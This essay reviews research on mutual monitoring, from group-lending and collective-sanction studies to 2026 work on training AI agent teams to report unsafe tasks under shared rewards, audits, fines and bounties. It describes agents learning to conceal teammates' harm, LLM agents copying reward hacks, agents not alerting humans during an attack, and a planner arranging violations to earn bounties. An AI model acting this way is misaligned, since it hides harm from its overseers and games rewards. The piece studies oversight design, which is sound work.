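Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, points out that people who work alongside each other may easily get information that is hard for an employer or a lender to get. His main example is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which made small loans to villagers in groups of about five. Two members could borrow at first, and the others had to wait to see whether those two repaid. A default put the whole group's credit at risk. According to Varian, Grameen recovered 98% of its loans, compared with 30% to 40% for conventional lenders there. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, because Grameen's members also chose their own groups and helped each other with repayments.

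Members who can recognise a bad borrower may still accept a bribe to let one in. In Varian's model, a bank interviews one randomly chosen member of a group and lends to everyone if that member is a good risk. Suppose each loan is $100, and a bad borrower offers four good borrowers $25 each from its loan to let it join. If they accept, each good borrower has an 80% chance of receiving a loan and the bribe, and a 20% chance of receiving nothing. Refusing is worthwhile only if each would make a profit of more than $100 from a loan. If the bank instead lends to members one after another and stops when someone fails to repay, the required profit falls to about $33, because the bad borrower may come first and default, which would end lending to the others.

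A team reward has much the same effect as the bribe, but the teammates don't have to agree to anything. If a harmful act raises the team's score, everyone who could have stopped it shares the gain.

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson extended the case for mutual monitoring to collective punishment. He argued that an authority might punish group members who are not to blame because they are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" (quoted in Chapkovski, 2021, *Strike one hundred to educate one*). On this view, the penalty works even if it barely affects the offender, as long as it leads the offender's neighbours to act.

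### When members protect each other

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn agreed that collective sanctions give group members a reason to regulate one another, but he argued that it can also be rational for them to do nothing or to join forces against the authority. Which response is best for them depends partly on the size of the group and how closely its members are tied to each other.

A single penalty can encourage both restraint and concealment. Suppose the team reward gives every member 4 points for a violation. The supervisor discovers 30% of violations and takes 20 points from every member for each one discovered. A member who learns of a violation can respond in several ways.

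| Response | Team reward | Expected penalty | Member's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Prevents the violation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps to hide it, which cuts discovery to 10% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Reports it afterwards | 4 | 20 | −16 |
| Reports it afterwards and is exempt from the penalty | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reports it in time to stop the work, and is exempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the group penalty, an agent does better by preventing a teammate's violation than by doing nothing, as Levinson's argument predicts. But it does better still by hiding the violation, and worst by reporting it, because a report makes the penalty certain. Exempting the reporter from the penalty solves this problem if the team keeps its reward. If the report stops the work and the team loses the reward, hiding the violation is again the best choice.

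Experiments with people offer little support for group penalties. Chapkovski had groups of three play 15 rounds of a game in which each member received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the contributions. Under individual sanctions, anyone caught contributing 10 tokens or fewer lost 7. Under collective sanctions, all three members lost 7 if any of them was caught doing so. In half of the conditions, members could also punish each other.

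Collective sanctions were ineffective overall. When members could punish each other, which is when mutual control should have helped most, they cooperated less under collective sanctions than under individual ones. Most participants called collective sanctions unfair. However, people caught by the computer tended to comply in the next round under collective sanctions, whereas they complied less under individual ones.

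The experiment only partly tests Levinson's argument. As Chapkovski notes, the computer's checks revealed every contribution at no cost, so members had no information that the authority lacked. The collective penalty was also flat, so a second low contribution did not increase it.

Chapkovski also describes an unpublished experiment by Dickson in which one of five group members could punish the other four together. This had a slight, short-lived benefit when the punisher gained from the group's cooperation, but it reduced cooperation when the punisher's interests conflicted with the group's. The second result fits Heckathorn's warning, though contributing less is a mild form of revolt.

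### Why a team reward makes reporting costly

Agents can learn during training to stay silent, even if they don't know about a penalty and so can't resent it. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, consider a team reward given for completed tasks whether or not they are safe. If a report stops an unsafe task, every agent loses the reward for it, including the reporter. Training can therefore teach the whole team to stay silent, although no agent has agreed to conceal anything.

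Existing methods for training models to admit their own misbehaviour mostly avoid this conflict. Casheekar and Tangirala describe one in which an honest confession earns a separate reward and doesn't change the reward for the main answer. In another, the agent calls a reporting tool whenever it acts on a hidden task, but the action still goes ahead. In both cases, reporting doesn't stop the harm during training, so the model loses little by doing it.

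Some agents report teammates' harmful acts without being trained to. In an experiment that Casheekar and Tangirala cite, 100 agents worked together on proofs of mathematical conjectures, and some complained about fraudulent proofs. Nobody was monitoring the complaints, and the agents could not remove a proof, so the fraud continued.

The research organisation METR reviewed transcripts from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face and found no agent that tried to alert humans (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). But those agents had no team reward, so the case does not test whether shared rewards discourage reporting.

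### A game of silent witnesses

Casheekar and Tangirala study the problem in a game where each task has several witnesses. Each agent decides once whether to report, and its report stops every task it witnesses, so a task is completed only if all of its witnesses stay silent.

To counter the reward for silence, an auditor checks agents at random and penalizes those that stayed silent about unsafe work. Whether an agent is penalized depends only on its own silence and on whether the auditor checks it, but training subtracts the penalty from the score that all the agents share. Silence can also bring a small fixed penalty, regardless of audits.

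Suppose each task has k witnesses, and all the agents share one network that makes each of them silent with probability p. If they choose independently, a task is completed with probability pᵏ. Let B be the total reward for completing all the tasks, and let D be the total expected cost of silence when every agent is silent, including fines. The team's expected reward is then

J(p) = Bpᵏ − Dp.

If everyone reports, p and the reward are both 0. If everyone is silent, the reward is B − D, so reporting is the team's best policy whenever D is greater than B. Casheekar and Tangirala illustrate the problem with B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4.

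| Probability of silence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | −0.81 |
| 0.9 | −0.69 |
| 1 | −0.5 |

A team scores half a point more when every agent reports harmful acts than when every agent stays silent. But universal silence is a local maximum, so the reward falls at first as a silent team begins to report, and a policy-gradient learner stays silent.

An example with one task and four witnesses shows the reason. Each witness has an expected fine of 0.375, which reporting avoids. If one witness reports, the team loses the whole reward of 1 and saves 0.375, leaving it 0.625 points worse off. Each of the other three can then save another 0.375 by reporting, with no further loss. The team gains 0.5 points if all four report, but no witness improves the score by reporting alone.

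The slope of the reward gives the general condition:

J′(p) = kBpᵏ⁻¹ − D.

At universal silence the slope is kB − D, where D is the expected loss from silence. In the example the slope is 2.5, and because it is positive, becoming slightly less silent lowers the reward. It stays positive until D reaches kB, which is 4. Reporting becomes the best policy as soon as D exceeds 1, but a silent team starts to report only when D is k times that high. More witnesses therefore make a silent team harder to change. With eight witnesses per task, D would have to exceed 8.

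For D between B and kB, setting the slope to zero gives the turning point:

p* = (D/(kB))^(1/(k−1)).

In the example, this threshold is the cube root of 0.375, or about 0.72. A team learns to report if its initial probability of silence is below the threshold, and learns to stay completely silent if it is above.

This trap exists even though the shared network trains on the whole team score, which is enough to prevent the dilution of penalties among copies. It comes from the agents' independent choices. If all of them instead act on one random draw, so that they report together or stay silent together, a task is completed with probability p and the expected reward becomes

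J(p) = (B − D)p.

In the example this is −0.5p, which rises steadily as silence becomes less likely. The four witnesses now switch together, so they avoid 1.5 points in fines when they give up the reward of 1.

### Placing the fines

A designer who gives the witnesses separate networks can get them all to report without raising the total expected fine. Suppose one witness has an expected fine of 1.1 and the other three split the remaining 0.4. The first witness's expected fine is more than the team could lose, so it learns to report whatever its teammates do. Since the task is then never completed, the others gain nothing by staying silent, and even their small fines are enough to make them report. With equal fines of 0.375, witnesses with separate networks would stay silent, because none would gain by reporting first.

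Casheekar and Tangirala turn this reasoning into a general test. The auditor looks for a group of agents sharing a network whose total expected penalty for silence exceeds the most they could gain from it. The auditor removes that group and all the tasks it witnesses, recalculates what the remaining groups could gain from silence, and repeats the search. If this removes every group, exact gradient updates lead the team to universal reporting from any starting point where no agent is certain to report or certain to stay silent. If some groups remain, a team that starts close enough to silence never reaches universal reporting, except in borderline cases.

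The test for whether teammates will report is a version of the harm ordering in which silence counts as the more harmful act. Reporting must score higher than silence for the first group, whatever its teammates do, and for each later group once the earlier groups have learned to report.

### Training silent teams to report

Casheekar and Tangirala tested these predictions on 24 networks of tasks and witnesses, which they call witness graphs. Each has 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task. The agents face eight recurring situations, four in which every task is unsafe and four in which every task is legitimate. They can tell the situations apart, but they have to learn from their rewards which ones call for a report.

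Every team first trained without audits until its agents were almost always silent. The auditor then began imposing fines, and training continued with PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Each condition had two training runs per graph. A run counts as a recovery if the team completes fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. All the conditions in the table have the same audit budget.

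| Condition | Unsafe tasks completed | Recoveries out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, independent choices | 99.99% | 0 |
| One network, a single draw for all agents | Under 0.01% | 48 |
| Witnesses of each task in different networks | 51.20% | 9 |
| Groups of the same sizes, agents shuffled | 84.79% | 0 |
| Shuffled groups with audits redesigned for them | 77.23% | 0 |
| Different networks, equal audit probabilities | 99.95% | 0 |

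Separating the witnesses lowered the completion rate of unsafe tasks by 33.59 percentage points compared with shuffled groups (95% interval 21.03 to 45.13). However, only 9 of 48 teams recovered, and 8 of those were on one type of graph, where each task's witnesses are neighbours on a ring. The comparison also favours separation, because Casheekar and Tangirala had designed the audits for the separated groups. When they redesigned the audits for the shuffled groups, the gap fell to 26.03 points, and when they also doubled the audit budget, it fell to 4.78 points, which could be due to chance. Separating witnesses therefore seems to help mainly when audits are scarce.

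The audits passed the elimination test for the separated groups on all 24 graphs, so exact updates would have led all of those teams to report. The trained networks had to learn from samples, and each silent agent initially reported only about once in 67,000 to 91,000 decisions. A typical training batch had an 82% chance of containing no report about unsafe work, and therefore no example of the reward for reporting. The same difficulty slows learning about any rare act, but here the designer wants the agents to learn the rare act. On a subset of graphs, training for four times as long raised recoveries from 8 to 14 out of 24.

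Removing the trap may not be the only reason the single draw succeeded. The single draw also made PPO's updates larger and limited its exploration to two joint actions, all silent or all reporting. Casheekar and Tangirala did not separate these effects. A team that always reports as a unit is also a poor safeguard if safe and unsafe tasks occur together, since it must stop all of them or none. This problem doesn't arise in their game because the tasks in each situation are either all safe or all unsafe.

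A second experiment kept the witnesses separate and varied only the placement of the audits. On 24 new graphs, teams completed 57.41% of unsafe tasks when the audits followed the elimination test, and 99.62% when the audits were placed to make silence as unprofitable as possible for every coalition of agents. Both plans had the same budget and the same total expected fines. The elimination test is a better guide to training because it checks whether any group has a reason to start reporting, whereas the alternative checks whether a coalition would profit by staying silent when everyone else reports. Even so, only 22 of 192 runs recovered under the better plan.

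Making agents report more often at the start can lead them to block legitimate work. When everyone reports during such work, an agent that falls silent incurs the fixed penalty for silence but can't restore the work, because its teammates' reports still stop it. Universal reporting is therefore also hard to escape. Casheekar and Tangirala reset five kinds of network so that agents began with a 75% chance of silence. On graphs with eight witnesses per task, every kind ended up blocking more than a tenth of legitimate tasks in at least 31 of 36 runs.

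These results come from games with a single step and networks with one layer of 32 units. The auditor knows which situations are unsafe, can always verify whether a silent agent witnessed unsafe work, and designs the audits from a correct list of witnesses. When the list was wrong for 10% of tasks, the share of unsafe tasks completed by teams with separated witnesses rose from 51.20% to 66.45%. In a team of language models, an agent may see only part of a teammate's work or fail to recognise the harm, so setting a fair fine for silence would be much harder. The agents in the game also never communicate, whereas real agents could send each other messages that spread warnings or excuses.

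### Fining only completed harm

In the game, a silent witness can be fined even if a teammate has already stopped the task. Casheekar and Tangirala show that this matters with an example of one task worth 1 point and two witnesses. The total expected fine is 1.5 when both are silent, and silence has no other cost. If the auditor fines silence itself, the expected reward is

J(p) = p² − 1.5p,

whose slope is positive when p is above 0.75, so a team that starts above that point learns to be silent. If the auditor fines the witnesses only when the task is completed, both the reward and the fines depend on both agents being silent:

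J(p) = p² − 1.5p² = −0.5p².

The slope is now negative at every probability between 0 and 1, so the team learns to report from any starting point in between.

Under both rules, the team gets −0.5 if everyone stays silent and 0 if everyone reports. The team loses 1 point when the first agent reports. If the auditor fines silence, that report saves only the reporter's own fine of 0.75, for a net loss of 0.25. If the auditor fines completed harm, the report saves both fines, for a net gain of 0.5. The second rule in effect broadcasts a penalty for the harm itself, so stopping the harm removes the whole penalty.

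Casheekar and Tangirala don't claim that this works with several tasks or in their trained networks. It also gives a second witness no reason to report. Once one witness always reports, the other scores the same whether it reports or not. That is harmless only as long as the first witness never misses an unsafe task. A fine for silence gives every witness its own reason to report. This protects the team better against one agent's mistake, but it makes a silent team harder to train to report.

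### Warnings and bounties

Agents can also restrain one another without involving a supervisor. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated this way, compared with 94% of those that could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

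Warnings from an honest teammate helped most when they came before the system had approved any cheating. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if a teammate's cheat was visible but unlabelled, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted in the record. In another experiment with a cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. In networks of 256 agents, 12% cheated after three rounds when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

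*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) likewise found that one honest agent could reduce cheating among its peers, but that messages had no effect on agents that had already decided. Mutual restraint therefore seems to depend on early warnings, but neither result shows that agents will choose to give them. In the large networks, Vaid planted the honest agents and decided whether they would speak. The agents also had fixed parameters and no team reward, so they lost nothing by warning a teammate.

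Rewarding reports can also offset what the reporter loses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that an agent should earn a bounty when it flags another agent's violation and an overseer confirms it. In the example with four witnesses, the first reporter gives up 1 point and saves 0.375, so a private bounty of more than 0.625 would make its report worthwhile even if everyone else stayed silent. The overseer would only have to check the reports it received, instead of searching for silent witnesses.

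But a bounty can let agents benefit from a teammate's violation. The four witnesses score 0 if there is no unsafe task, but if there is one, each can earn more than 0.625 by reporting it. A planning agent might therefore do better by assigning unsafe work and then reporting the agent that did it. An equally large fine for silence creates the same incentive to report without rewarding anyone when harm occurs, but the supervisor then has to find out which agents witnessed the harm and didn't report it.
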